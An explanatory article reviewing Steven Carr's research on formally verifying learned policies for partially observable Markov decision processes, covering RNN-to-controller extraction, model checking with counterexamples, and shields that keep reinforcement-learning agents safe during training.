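# Steven Carr's research on verified learning under partial observability

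## Who is Steven Carr, and what problem did his doctoral research address?

Steven Carr is an aerospace engineer who studies autonomous systems, meaning machines such as drones and rovers that choose their own actions. He did his doctoral research at the University of Texas at Austin in Ufuk Topcu's group. His main papers combine machine learning with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its requirements. They study agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings, such as a robot that notices an obstacle only when it is close. Machine learning can produce good behaviour for such an agent, but Carr and his co-authors also want to prove that the agent will stay out of danger, because good test results do not guarantee this.

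### Career

Carr graduated from the University of Sydney in 2014 with a B.Eng./B.Sc. in aerospace and mathematics, and received an M.S. in aerospace engineering and engineering mechanics from the University of Texas at Austin in 2018. Both dates come from his profile at Austin, which is otherwise out of date. The heading calls him a postdoctoral fellow at the university's Center for Autonomy, but the text below still describes him as pursuing a Ph.D. The center brings together several research groups in control, machine learning, game theory and formal methods. The university lists Topcu as a director, and NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among the funders.

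Web searches found no record of Carr's dissertation, including its title, year or committee. The csauthors.net bibliography *Steven Carr* has a category for Ph.D. theses but lists none. A thesis may still exist, but the date of his doctorate remains unknown.

His later positions are only a little clearer. *Adaptive planning for risk-aware predictive digital twins* (Tezzele, Carr and colleagues, 2024) lists him at Austin's Oden Institute, the computational science institute that houses the center. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, September 2025) still lists him at the university, though an affiliation on a paper sometimes reflects where the work began rather than where the author works now. On 1 December 2026, the member list on the Center for Autonomy's *Autonomous Systems Group* page did not include him.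 Searches found no post after the fellowship.

Steven Carr is a common name, but the ORCID 0000-0002-5661-3768, a permanent identifier for researchers, distinguishes this Carr from others. The csauthors.net page links that ORCID to Sydney and Austin and to at least 22 papers between 2018 and 2025, though it counts some works twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper.

### The collaboration

Topcu is a professor of aerospace engineering whose group develops methods for designing and verifying autonomous systems. Nils Jansen, a computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, also appears throughout Carr's main line of work. In the slides for a talk, *Machine Learning and Formal Verification (and Humans) Join Forces?* (2019), Jansen traced his path from RWTH Aachen to Austin and then to Radboud. The slides give no dates for these moves, so it is unclear whether he and Carr overlapped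 in Texas.

Their joint work began with a 2018 conference paper that used human players as a source of policies. In 2019, Carr, Jansen and co-authors, including some in Nijmegen and Freiburg, published *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, with funding from DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research. Carr, Jansen and Topcu then wrote a 2020 conference paper and a journal article, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021). The three also wrote *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2021) with two other co-authors.

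Sebastian Junges, also of Radboud, wrote one paper with Carr, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding Under Partial Observability* (2023), together with Jansen and Topcu. The 2019 paper had already used a construction for adding memory to a model from a 2018 paper by Junges, Jansen and others. Carr's most recent work with Jansen is *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (2024), a seven-author paper by Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues. It appeared at the ECAI conference in 2025, according to the reference list of *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025).

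### A robot in a corridor

One small gridworld is enough to explain the terms the papers share. A gridworld is a map of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. This one has seven cells in a row, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. Cell 1 is called A and cell 7 is called B. A robot starts in cell 4 and must visit A and then B. At each step it tries to move left or right, but with probability 0.1 its wheels slip and it stays put.

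The robot sees only its own cell and the cells directly beside it. It can see A from cell 2 and B from cell 6. Cells 3, 4 and 5 look identical because each has bare floor on every side.

This is a **partially observable Markov decision process**, or POMDP: a model of an agent that acts under chance and sees only observations, not the true state. Formally it consists of

- a finite set $S$ of states (the seven positions),
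- a finite set $Act$ of actions (left and right),
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$,
- a finite set $Z$ of observations and a function $O$ that links states to observations.

Many versions add a reward or a cost, here one unit per step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. In the 2019 paper, each state produces one fixed observation, while the 2025 paper on compositional shields allows noisy sensors, so $O(z \mid s)$ is a probability. This difference in definition matters little because, as Galesloot and colleagues note, any POMDP with noisy observations has an equivalent one with fixed observations.

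What the robot can work out about its position is its **belief**, a probability distribution over the states. Suppose it tries to move left twice and still sees nothing but floor. From the slip probability alone, it would be in cell 2 with probability 0.81, in cell 3 with probability 0.18 and in cell 4 with probability 0.01. But from cell 2 it would see A, so cell 2 drops out. Rescaling the other two gives about 0.95 for cell 3 and 0.05 for cell 4. The general rule is Bayes' rule: after action $a$ and observation $z$, the new belief $b'$ satisfies

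$$b'(s') \propto O(z \mid s') \sum_{s \in S} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The corridor has only seven states, but a belief can assign them any probabilities that add up to one. A planner that treats beliefs as states therefore faces an infinite space.

A **policy**, which Carr's 2018 and 2019 papers call a "strategy", is a rule that chooses actions from what the agent has observed. In general, it maps the whole history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The simplest kind is memoryless and uses only the latest observation. A policy that is both memoryless and deterministic is not enough here, because a robot that always goes left on bare floor reaches A but never gets back across to B, and one that always goes right never reaches A.

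The robot can use random choices instead of memory, but the job then takes longer. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose its direction in every cell between the two ends, and turns round at the ends. It then needs 27 successful moves on average to reach A and another 36 to get from A to B. Each successful move takes an average of $1/0.9$ attempts, so the job takes 70 steps on average.

A policy with one bit of memory does far better. A **finite-state controller** is a policy with a fixed, finite number of memory nodes. It has an initial node, an action mapping that picks a distribution over actions from the current node and observation, and an update rule that picks the next node. Two nodes are enough for the corridor. In the first node, the robot heads left until it is at A, then it switches to the second node and heads right. This takes nine successful moves, or 10 steps on average.

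Somebody had to design those two nodes, though, and in a harder task the right number of nodes and the right rule for moving between them may be far from obvious. A **recurrent neural network** (RNN) avoids this design problem. It carries a memory, stored as a list of real numbers, from one step to the next, and training shapes what goes into that memory. The drawback, as Galesloot and colleagues explain, is that one can only estimate an RNN policy's expected performance by running simulations. With a finite-state controller, one can calculate it exactly.

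### From a policy to a proof

The exact calculation first combines the policy with the POMDP. The controller fixes how the robot acts in every situation, so only chance determines what happens next, and the result is the **induced Markov chain**. In the corridor, each state of the chain is a pair of a cell and a memory node, and there are at most fourteen states. From the pair (cell 4, first node), the chain moves to (cell 3, first node) with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. The chain is fully observable to whoever analyses it, so they can tell cell 4 from cell 3 even though the robot still cannot.

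The second ingredient is a requirement that a computer can process. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a survey that Carr co-wrote, treat models and specifications as the two building blocks of the field: a model describes what a system does, a specification what it should do. Carr's early papers use **temporal logic specifications**, which are precise requirements on behaviour over time. The logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and" and "not":

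- $\lozenge\, A$: at some point, A holds;
- $\square\, A$: A holds always;
- $\bigcirc\, A$: A holds at the next step;
- $C \;\mathsf{U}\; A$: C holds until A does, and A does eventually hold.

The robot's job in the corridor is to reach A and then B, written $\lozenge(A \wedge \lozenge B)$. If $X$ stands for hitting an obstacle, then $\neg X \;\mathsf{U}\; A$ means reaching A without a collision on the way. A complete specification also needs a bound, such as a probability of at least 0.95 for $\neg X \;\mathsf{U}\; A$, or an expected number of steps of at most 12 for the corridor job.

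Most learning systems rely on a reward alone. Carr and colleagues go further because, as they argue in the 2019 paper, temporal logic can describe tasks that reward functions cannot express. Jansen objected more bluntly in the 2019 talk that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, maximises expected reward and neglects safety. A designer can attach a large penalty to collisions, but the penalty is then traded off against everything else in the reward, and the designer still has no bound on how often collisions will happen.

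**Model checking** is an exhaustive computation that decides whether a model meets a specification. For the corridor it amounts to one linear equation per state of the chain. If $x(c, n)$ is the expected number of steps still to go from cell $c$ in memory node $n$, then

$$x(4, n_1) = 1 + 0.9\, x(3, n_1) + 0.1\, x(4, n_1),$$

and similarly for the other pairs. Solving the system gives 10 for the starting position, so the two-node controller meets the bound of 12. The coin-tossing policy, at 70, fails it. Requirements about order need some extra bookkeeping, for which the model checker typically pairs the model with a small automaton that tracks how much of the formula a run has fulfilled. Programs such as PRISM and Storm carry out these computations, and by the account in the 2019 paper the methods cope with chains of billions of states.

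### Hard to find, easy to check

Checking the two-node controller took a handful of equations, but finding the best policy for an arbitrary POMDP is much harder. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that when the task has no fixed time limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every POMDP. The difficulty arises because the best action may depend on the entire history, which can grow without limit.

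Simplifying the task helps less than one might hope. Carr and colleagues go through the known results:

| Restricted version of the problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best reward over a finite horizon, limited memory | PSPACE-complete |
| Best policy with no memory at all | NP-hard |
| Temporal logic specification, limited memory | EXPTIME-complete |

NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, and PSPACE-complete problems have none unless P equals PSPACE. Most computer scientists doubt both equalities. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. However, a model checker can check whether a given finite-memory policy meets the specification, and the time this takes is polynomial in the size of the induced chain.

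Carr's early papers rely on the fact that checking a policy takes little computation, while searching for one is infeasible in general. An unreliable source can therefore propose a policy, because the model checker will reject it if it is bad. Jansen calls this "Guess a Strategy and Verify!" in his slides, and introduces the same idea with the words "Be Lazy" in a later talk, *AI Safety via Formal Verification* (2020). In the 2018 paper, the guesses came from people playing an arcade-game version of the problem. From 2019, they came from an RNN.

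The method is sound but not complete. Any policy that passes meets the specification in the model, but if every guess fails, it is still unknown whether a good policy exists. The guessing could in principle go on forever, so the 2019 procedure stops after a set number of rounds or when progress gets too slow. A policy that passes also may not be the best one.

Even a running time polynomial in the size of the chain can be long, because the chain can be enormous. In one of the 2019 benchmarks, a robot crosses a square grid while an obstacle moves randomly. Each state records both positions, so the number of states grows roughly with the fourth power of the grid's side, from 1,088 on a four-by-four grid to 4,045,840 on a thirty-by-thirty one. The controller's memory multiplies the count again. On the four-by-four grid, a controller with two nodes brings it to 13,373 states and one with eight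 nodes to 53,477.

The proof also holds only for the robot in the model, with exactly the slip probability that the designer wrote down. If the real wheels slip twice as often, the figure of 10 steps is wrong, and the model checker cannot detect the error. Galesloot and colleagues, including Carr, argue that it is unrealistic to assume that probabilities are known exactly when they come from historical data or imprecise sensors, and their paper replaces each probability with a range.

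For the first RNN papers, however, the main difficulty was the network's memory. A model checker for finite chains needs a finite set of memory nodes, but an RNN's memory is a list of real numbers that can take infinitely many values. Researchers therefore have to convert the learned policy into a finite-state controller before they can check it.

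## How can a learned policy with memory be verified?

Carr's four papers on this question, published from 2018 to 2021, all use the same loop:

1. Get a candidate policy, from a human player or from an RNN.
2. Apply it to a POMDP whose states and probabilities are all known. This gives an induced Markov chain.
3. Run a model checker on the chain. If the policy meets the specification, stop.
4. If it fails, find out where it does badly, collect new training data there, and try again.

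The fourth step relies on a **counterexample**, the set of critical states or decisions that explains why the specification fails. Computing it takes little extra work, because model checking gives the probability of success from every state of the chain. A state is critical if the probability of success from it is below a chosen threshold. For example, a robot that crashes on one trip in five may be safe on most of the map, and the counterexample shows where it is unsafe.

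### A human player supplies the policy

*Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple game in which a person steers an agent across a grid to a goal, avoiding one fixed obstacle and one that moves at random. The player has a map of the fixed features but does not know the agent's exact position, and sees obstacles only in the eight cells around the agent. Each of those cells is either blocked or free, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible observations.

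The program counts how often the player chooses each action after each observation and turns the counts into probabilities. If the player went left 30 times and up 10 times after the same observation, the policy goes left with probability 0.75 and up with probability 0.25. The resulting policy has no memory, but its random choices partly make up for that.

To decide how much play they needed, the authors used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, the number of inputs $n$ must satisfy

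$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}.$$

An error of 0.05 at 99% confidence requires 1,060 inputs. Pooling similar situations reduced this to 265. For example, moving right, away from an obstacle at the bottom left, counts as the same reaction as moving left, away from one at the top right.

This bound is weaker than it looks, because Hoeffding's inequality covers only one estimated probability at a time, and 1,060 inputs spread evenly over 256 observations would leave only about four per observation. But the final proof does not depend on the bound, because the model checker tests the finished policy regardless of how good the data were.

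On a 4×4 grid, the first policy reached the goal safely with probability 0.129. The authors then restarted the game in critical states and asked the player what to do there. The program raised the probability of the player's chosen action, with larger increases where the current policy was more likely to fail. This probability of reaching the goal safely rose to 0.521, 0.721 and 0.799 over three rounds, and a fourth brought no further gain. An agent that could see everything would succeed with probability 1, but nobody knows how close to that an agent with a partial view could get.

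For comparison, the authors ran PRISM-POMDP, an extension of the PRISM model checker that searches for a policy directly by approximating the space of beliefs. It was faster on the smallest grids but ran out of memory at 6×6, while the human-based method handled grids up to 10×10 and ran out of memory at 11×11. The comparison covers only running times and model sizes, not how good the human policies were on the larger grids.

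### An RNN replaces the player

In the 2019 paper, Carr and colleagues generated the training data by computer. They computed a policy for an agent that can see the full state, which is a much easier problem. They then recorded that agent's actions and what an agent with only a partial view would have observed at each step. The RNN learned to predict the actions from the observations.

Carr and his coauthors wrote the rule for moving between memory nodes by hand, for instance "go to the next node when an observation repeats". The RNN supplied only the action probabilities for each pair of node and observation. Because there were finitely many pairs, they could construct a finite-state controller by querying the network for each one.

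If the controller failed, a small optimisation problem improved it at each observation $z$ that involved a critical decision:

$$\max_{\sigma(\cdot \mid z)} \; \min_{s:\, O(s) = z} \; \sum_{a} \sigma(a \mid z) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, p^*(s').$$

Here $\sigma(a \mid z)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ after observing $z$, and $p^*(s')$ is the probability of success from state $s'$ in the last model check. States that look alike must share action probabilities, so the program chooses the probabilities that maximize the lowest chance of success among these states. The improvement is only local because the program assumes that nothing changes elsewhere. The authors then generated new paths from the critical states and retrained the RNN on those paths.

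Their main test, Navigation(c), asks an agent to cross a grid of side c and reach a goal without hitting a fixed or moving obstacle. These are the results for Navigation(4):

| Method | Probability of safe arrival | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RNN, no memory | 0.82 | 23 s |
| RNN, 2 memory nodes | 0.91 | 47 s |
| RNN, 8 memory nodes | 0.92 | 85 s |
| PRISM-POMDP | 0.93 | 1,035 s |

The RNN method's result was within 0.01 of PRISM-POMDP's and took less than a tenth of the time. PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory on the next grid, 5×5, while the RNN method got as far as Navigation(30), which has about 4 million states. There it took about seven hours to find a policy that arrives safely with probability 0.95. That policy had no memory, and its training data came from a 10×10 grid. Training on a smaller grid can work because the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, which look much the same on a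 grid of any size. On Navigation(40), the method exceeded the time limit of about 28 hours.

More memory did not always help. On the 10×10 grid, a controller with four nodes scored 0.85 and one with eight scored 0.81. The procedure is a heuristic search with some randomness, and a larger controller gives it more chances to make a mistake.

The method did poorly on RockSample, a standard test in which a Mars rover earns rewards by drilling good rocks. The rover can first "check" a rock, which gives a noisy reading of its quality. The training data came from an agent that sees the full state and already knows which rocks are good, so the "check" action never appeared in it. This is a general weakness of learning from an agent with full information, because it never needs to gather any. With five rocks on a 5×5 grid, the RNN method earned an expected reward of 18.40, against 19.23 for SolvePOMDP,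 a conventional planning tool. By 2021 the authors were forcing the rover to check the nearest rock from time to time, a fix they described as far from optimal.

### Extracting the memory from the network

Designing memory by hand requires understanding the task in advance. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), Carr, Jansen and Topcu instead took the memory from the RNN. They adapted quantized bottleneck insertion, a technique Anurag Koul, Alan Fern and Sam Greydanus published in 2019.

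The bottleneck is a small extra network that passes the RNN's memory through $B$ neurons, each of which can only output −1, 0 or 1. The memory can then take at most $3^B$ values, which is 9 for two neurons and 27 for three. Carr and his coauthors run the modified RNN on the POMDP and record each memory value, the action, the next observation and the next memory value. Each distinct memory value becomes a node of the controller, and the recorded transitions become its update rule. The network still supplies the action probabilities at each node. In practice only a few of the possible values occur, and the controllers in the 2020 paper had 2 to 16 nodes.

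A toy problem in the paper shows why the number of memory nodes matters. An agent starts in state $s_0$, $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and all three look "blue" to it. It can go up or down, and it has to reach a target state with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds only from $s_2$, so its probability of success is 1/3. The counterexample consists of $s_0$ and $s_1$, each paired with the single memory node. A two-node controller can meet the requirement by going up first and then, if it still sees blue, going down.

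### More data or more memory?

When an extracted controller fails, there are two likely explanations. The RNN may not have learned what to do, or the controller may have too few nodes to reproduce what the RNN has learned. The authors tell these apart by measuring how random the controller's choices are at the critical decisions. For action probabilities $\mu(a)$, the entropy is

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_{a} \mu(a) \log_{|Act|} \mu(a),$$

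which is 0 when the controller always picks the same action and 1 when it picks all of them equally often. The procedure averages this over the counterexample and compares the result with a threshold, 0.5 in the toy problem. High entropy suggests that the RNN has no clear preference, so the procedure generates more training data. Low entropy suggests that the RNN has a clear preference but the controller cannot express it, so the procedure allows more memory. The always-up controller has entropy 0, and the procedure correctly moves on to two nodes. (An outline early in the 2020 preprint states this rule the wrong way round. The detailed account later in the preprint and the 2021 paper both give it as above.)

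Experiments in the 2021 paper give the test some support. The entropy of the extracted controllers fell as the training data grew. With little data, controllers with more nodes tended to make more arbitrary choices, so adding memory too early can make a controller worse.

High entropy can also come from too little memory. The coin-tossing robot in the corridor has the highest possible entropy in every middle cell because it lacks memory, but the entropy test would wrongly indicate that it needs more data.

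### How good are the extracted controllers?

Automatic extraction helped most on large problems. In Maze(10), an agent that can detect only the walls next to it has to find a goal in as few steps as possible. The hand-designed controller had 11 nodes and needed 100.21 steps on average, while the extracted one had 5 nodes and needed 23.02. In the smallest maze, the hand-designed memory already suited the task and did slightly better, needing 4.31 steps against 4.33 for the extracted memory.

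Carr and colleagues describe their results as "within 2% of the optimum". Readers can check this in their table for the seven tasks where a conventional solver also finished. The figures are expected numbers of steps for the mazes and grids, where lower is better, and probabilities of safe arrival for Navigation(4).

| Task | Extracted controller | Best conventional result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
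| Maze(1) | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.7% |
| Maze(2) | 5.34 | 5.23 | 2.1% |
| Maze(5) | 13.29 | 12.04 | 10.4% |
| Grid(3) | 2.90 | 2.88 | 0.7% |
| Grid(4) | 4.20 | 4.13 | 1.7% |
| Grid(5) | 5.91 | 5.42 | 9.0% |
| Navigation(4) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.1% |

The 2% claim holds for four of the seven tasks and narrowly fails for Maze(2). It fails by a wide margin for Maze(5) and Grid(5), the largest maze and grid with a result to compare against. No conventional solver finished on bigger problems, so the distance from the optimum there is unknown. The 2021 paper repeats the claim.

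The extracted controller's probability for Navigation(10) also differs between the two papers. It is 0.90 in the 2020 table and 0.85 in the 2021 table, although the running time is the same to a hundredth of a second.

### Building the task into the model

In a more complicated task, the RNN's memory has to track both where the agent might be and how much of the task it has completed. In the 2021 journal article, Carr and colleagues separated the two with a "task-aware" product model.

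They first translate the temporal logic specification into an automaton of the kind model checkers use to track progress. For the corridor task of visiting A and then B, the automaton needs only three states: "A not yet visited", "A visited" and "done". They then combine the automaton with the POMDP, so that each state of the product records the robot's position and its progress. For the seven-cell corridor, the product has at most 21 states.

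This changes the training data and the counterexamples. The all-seeing teacher now acts on the state of the task as well as the position. A counterexample can now show that the robot gets into trouble in cell 4 only after visiting A, whereas before it would have listed only cell 4 and a memory node. Retraining can then start in cell 4 with A already visited.

The test was a "slippery" delivery task, in which an agent must go back and forth between two places forever without hitting an obstacle, and sometimes slips sideways. On a 4×4 grid, the product model raised the probability of success from 0.80 to 0.85, while PRISM-POMDP reached 0.90. On a 5×5 grid, it raised the probability from 0.89 to 0.91, while PRISM-POMDP reached 0.93. On larger grids, the method already reached 0.98 or 0.99, and the product model made no difference. It did not help with Navigation either, because "reach the goal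 without a collision" is simple enough that the automaton adds almost nothing.

The product model also increases computing time. The paper reports an increase of about 150%, but its table shows smaller increases on the slippery tasks, from 11% on the 4×4 grid to 132% on the 10×10 grid. The method solved Navigation(30) without the product model but ran out of time with it.

In the 2021 paper, the whole procedure took 312 seconds for Navigation(5). Training the RNN took 66% of that time, and verification took 2.2 seconds, or 0.7%. On very large models, building and checking the Markov chain takes up much more of the time and eventually causes the timeouts.

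### What the proof covers

The proof applies to the extracted controller but not to the RNN, because the controller only approximates the network and the two may act differently after some histories. Carr and his co-authors acknowledge this in both the 2019 and the 2021 papers. The simplest solution is to run the controller on the robot instead of the network.

As with the corridor robot, the proof also covers only the model, not the real machine. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note this limit for formal methods in general. All the evidence in these four papers comes from simulated benchmarks, most of them small grids, so it does not show how well the guarantees hold on a physical robot.

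Finally, the loop may never find a policy that passes. In the experiments, the authors always ran ten rounds and reported the best result. They saw little improvement after the eighth round, or beyond a memory setting of six to eight.

### Where the approach stands now

The closest successor is *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, including Jansen. They credit the 2021 paper as the first to extract finite-state controllers from RNNs to get verified policies for POMDPs, but criticise it for training the RNN on the actions of an all-seeing agent and for giving the user too little control over the controller's size.

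Their system, Lexpop, fixes both problems. It trains the RNN by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator, so the network learns from the results of its own actions under partial observability. For extraction, it can train a second network whose memory has a fixed number of nodes, set by the user. The model checker Storm then evaluates the extracted controller exactly.

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading conventional solver, on seven models and gave each about 30 minutes. Lexpop's controllers did better on five. On the largest model, with 520,000 states, Lexpop's controller reached the target with probability 0.58, against 0.40 for SAYNT. The RNN scored about 0.61 in simulation, so extracting the controller lost little performance. SAYNT was clearly better on the rocks-16 model, with an expected reward of −36.91 against −48.70.

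Hudák and colleagues could not get Carr's method to run, so there is no direct comparison. Carr's largest grid had more states, about 4 million, but automatic extraction took about 17 hours on it and used training data from a smaller grid.

A second line of work uses the same loop without a neural network. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a planner that uses random sampling to suggest a good action after any given history. Its method, CPLUS, queries the planner about selected histories and builds a finite-state controller from the answers, using a variant of L*, a classic algorithm for learning automata. A model checker then tests the controller. If the controller is not safe enough, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a set of paths that end badly. CPLUS searches those paths for a point where the controller and the planner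 choose different actions, and corrects the controller there.

Unlike Carr's loop, CPLUS is guaranteed to eventually find a controller that passes if the planner's own policy is safe enough, with a small margin, and needs only finite memory. In one test, a robot had to go right 50 times and then down, without being able to tell the cells apart. CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, found none in ten minutes. But the test models were small, with at most 400 states, and CPLUS performs poorly when there are many possible observations. On random 20×20 grids, it never reached a safety probability of 0.5 in five attempts, while PAYNT did in four.

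Carr and his co-authors model-check every controller they extract, so their method as a whole does provide formal guarantees. Chakraborty and colleagues, citing the 2021 paper, write that methods that extract automata from RNNs "do not provide formal guarantees", but this is true only of the extraction step.

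## How can an agent stay safe while it is still learning?

The method in the previous section checks a policy after training, which is too late if the training is dangerous. In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out that an action is harmful by taking it and getting a bad reward. Early in training it chooses actions more or less at random, so a drone that learns this way has to crash to learn which actions cause crashes.

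In their 2023 paper, Carr and colleagues use a **shield**, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, to keep the agent safe while it learns. Topcu and others had proposed shields in 2018 for reinforcement learning agents that see the full state. In a POMDP, the shield has to work without knowing the true state.

### Belief supports and shields

The shield keeps track of the **belief support**, the set of states the agent could be in, given its history. In the corridor from the first section, a robot that starts in cell 4, tries to move left twice and still sees bare floor has the belief support {3, 4}. The probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 play no role. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the belief support $B$ becomes

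$$B' = \{\, s' : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

The agent must meet a **reach-avoid specification**, which means reaching a target state with probability one and never entering a bad state. A belief support is winning if some policy can still meet the specification from it, and a **winning region** is a set of winning belief supports. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could come next is in the winning region.

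For example, suppose a robot is in one of two cells, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that look the same. In $s_1$ the target is on the right and a pit is on the left, while in $s_2$ they are swapped. The robot can also back up, which takes it from $s_1$ to a red cell and from $s_2$ to a blue one. Moving forward then returns it to the cell it came from.

| Belief support | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
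| $\{s_1, s_2\}$ | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| $\{s_1\}$ | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| $\{s_2\}$ | allowed | blocked | allowed |

At first the robot could be in either cell. Going right is safe in $s_1$, but the shield blocks it because the robot might be in $s_2$, even if the chance of that is one in a million. If the robot backs up, sees red and moves forward again, its belief support is $\{s_1\}$, and the shield lets it go right.

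The shield would also let the robot move back and forth between $s_1$ and the red cell forever, without falling into the pit or reaching the target. The robot is therefore guaranteed to reach the target only if it also meets a condition called fairness. An agent that keeps returning to a situation must keep trying every action allowed there. A policy that gives every allowed action a positive probability is fair. Even then, there is no upper limit on how long the agent may take to reach the target.

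### Computing the winning region

The shields in the 2023 paper come from an earlier algorithm. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, compute a winning region before training starts, using a satisfiability solver. This is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Here the formula describes a memoryless policy that wins. Its variables record which actions the policy takes after each observation and which states it can then reach. The constraints require that

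- the policy takes at least one action after each observation,
- it can reach no bad state,
- every state it can reach has a possible next state that is closer to the target.

Memoryless policies are often too weak, so the algorithm builds on the ones it has already found. In the two-cell example, it might first find the policy "forward on red, otherwise right", which wins from $s_1$ and the red cell, and then "forward on blue, otherwise left", which wins from $s_2$ and the blue cell. It adds each policy to the model as a "shortcut", a single action that leads straight to the target from any state where the policy wins. The solver can then find a solution for $\{s_1, s_2\}$, which is to back up, then take the first shortcut on red and the second on blue. The winning region grows backwards from the target until the solver finds nothing new.

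The algorithm does not have to list the belief supports, so it can handle models that have very many of them. One test model, a grid with traps, has 37 states and about 1.1 billion belief supports, and the algorithm took 2 seconds on it. A larger version has 65 states and about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ belief supports, and the algorithm took 30 seconds. Junges and colleagues also ran a standard model checker on a compact encoding of all the belief supports, and it finished on only three of twelve models. The solver-based algorithm can miss part of the winning region, in which case the shield is stricter than it needs to be but still safe.

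### What the designer has to know

Whether a policy wins depends only on which transitions are possible, because the specification requires probabilities of exactly zero and one. The designer can therefore use a **partial model**, which contains the possible transitions but not how likely they are. The verification method in the previous section requires every probability.

For the full reach-avoid guarantee, the partial model must contain exactly the transitions of the real system. For avoidance alone, it may contain extra ones. Formally, Carr and colleagues require that

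$$P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \implies P'(s' \mid s, a) > 0,$$

where $P$ is the real system and $P'$ the partial model. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. They can ruin the guarantee of reaching the target, though, for instance if the only way there is through a door that opens in the model but never in reality. (One sentence in the paper gives the avoidance condition the wrong way round, requiring every transition in the partial model to exist in the real system. The theorem needs the condition above.)

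The approach's main weakness is that the guarantee fails if the model omits a real transition. Suppose the robot in the example sometimes slides from the red cell into $s_2$, and the designer did not know this. The shield would still use the belief support $\{s_1\}$ and would let the robot walk into the pit.

Collecting data does not fully solve this problem. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out that no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, since it may just be rare. A common solution is to assume a minimum probability for every real transition. If the minimum is 0.01, for example, 459 tries of an action will miss a given transition less than 1% of the time. With this assumption, they learn a range for each transition probability and build a shield that is safe with high confidence for every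 value in the range. In their experiments, shields built from simple point estimates often fell short of the required safety level when data were limited. But their method needs samples of every action in every state before training, which they took from a simulator, and it assumes that the agent sees the full state.

An agent can also start with no model. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn a model from the agent's experience and rebuild the shield at regular intervals. Their first shield allows every action, so the agent still makes mistakes early on. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates the shield during training but, like Carr's work, assumes the possible transitions are known.

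### The 2023 experiments

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six gridworlds with 37 to 5,976 states:

- **Obstacle:** cross a grid of traps, starting from an uncertain position.
- **Refuel:** cross a grid without running out of fuel.
- **Rocks:** collect valuable rocks and avoid dangerous ones.
- **Avoid:** reach a goal while keeping away from patrolling robots.
- **Evade:** reach an exit before a faster robot catches the agent.
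- **Intercept:** catch a robot before it escapes.

Computing a shield took between 2 seconds and about 3 minutes. They trained agents with five deep learning algorithms (DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE) and counted safety violations for REINFORCE, which trained for 5,000 episodes in each gridworld. These are the averages over the six:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
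|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agent without a shield broke the rules in 63% of its training episodes, with at most one violation possible per episode. The shielded agent had no violations, as the theorem predicts when the partial model is correct. The experiments did not test an incorrect model.

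The last two rows show how much of the safe behaviour the agent had learned itself. In both cases, it trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes. When the shield was removed suddenly, the agent had to discover the consequences of the blocked actions for the first time. With gradual removal, the shield was active at each step with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. Because the shield was still on some of the time during learning, it helped limit the violations in that period to 27. The 5 violations afterwards are therefore better evidence that the agent had learned to do without it. However, safety is not guaranteed once the shield is off.

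### Does a shield help the agent learn?

In most of the gridworlds, shielded agents also learned faster. The reward comes mainly at the end of a successful run, and an agent that keeps crashing rarely gets that far. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. In Avoid, agents without a shield learned to stay in a corner where the patrols could not reach them, and their average reward was −100, compared with a best possible reward of 991.

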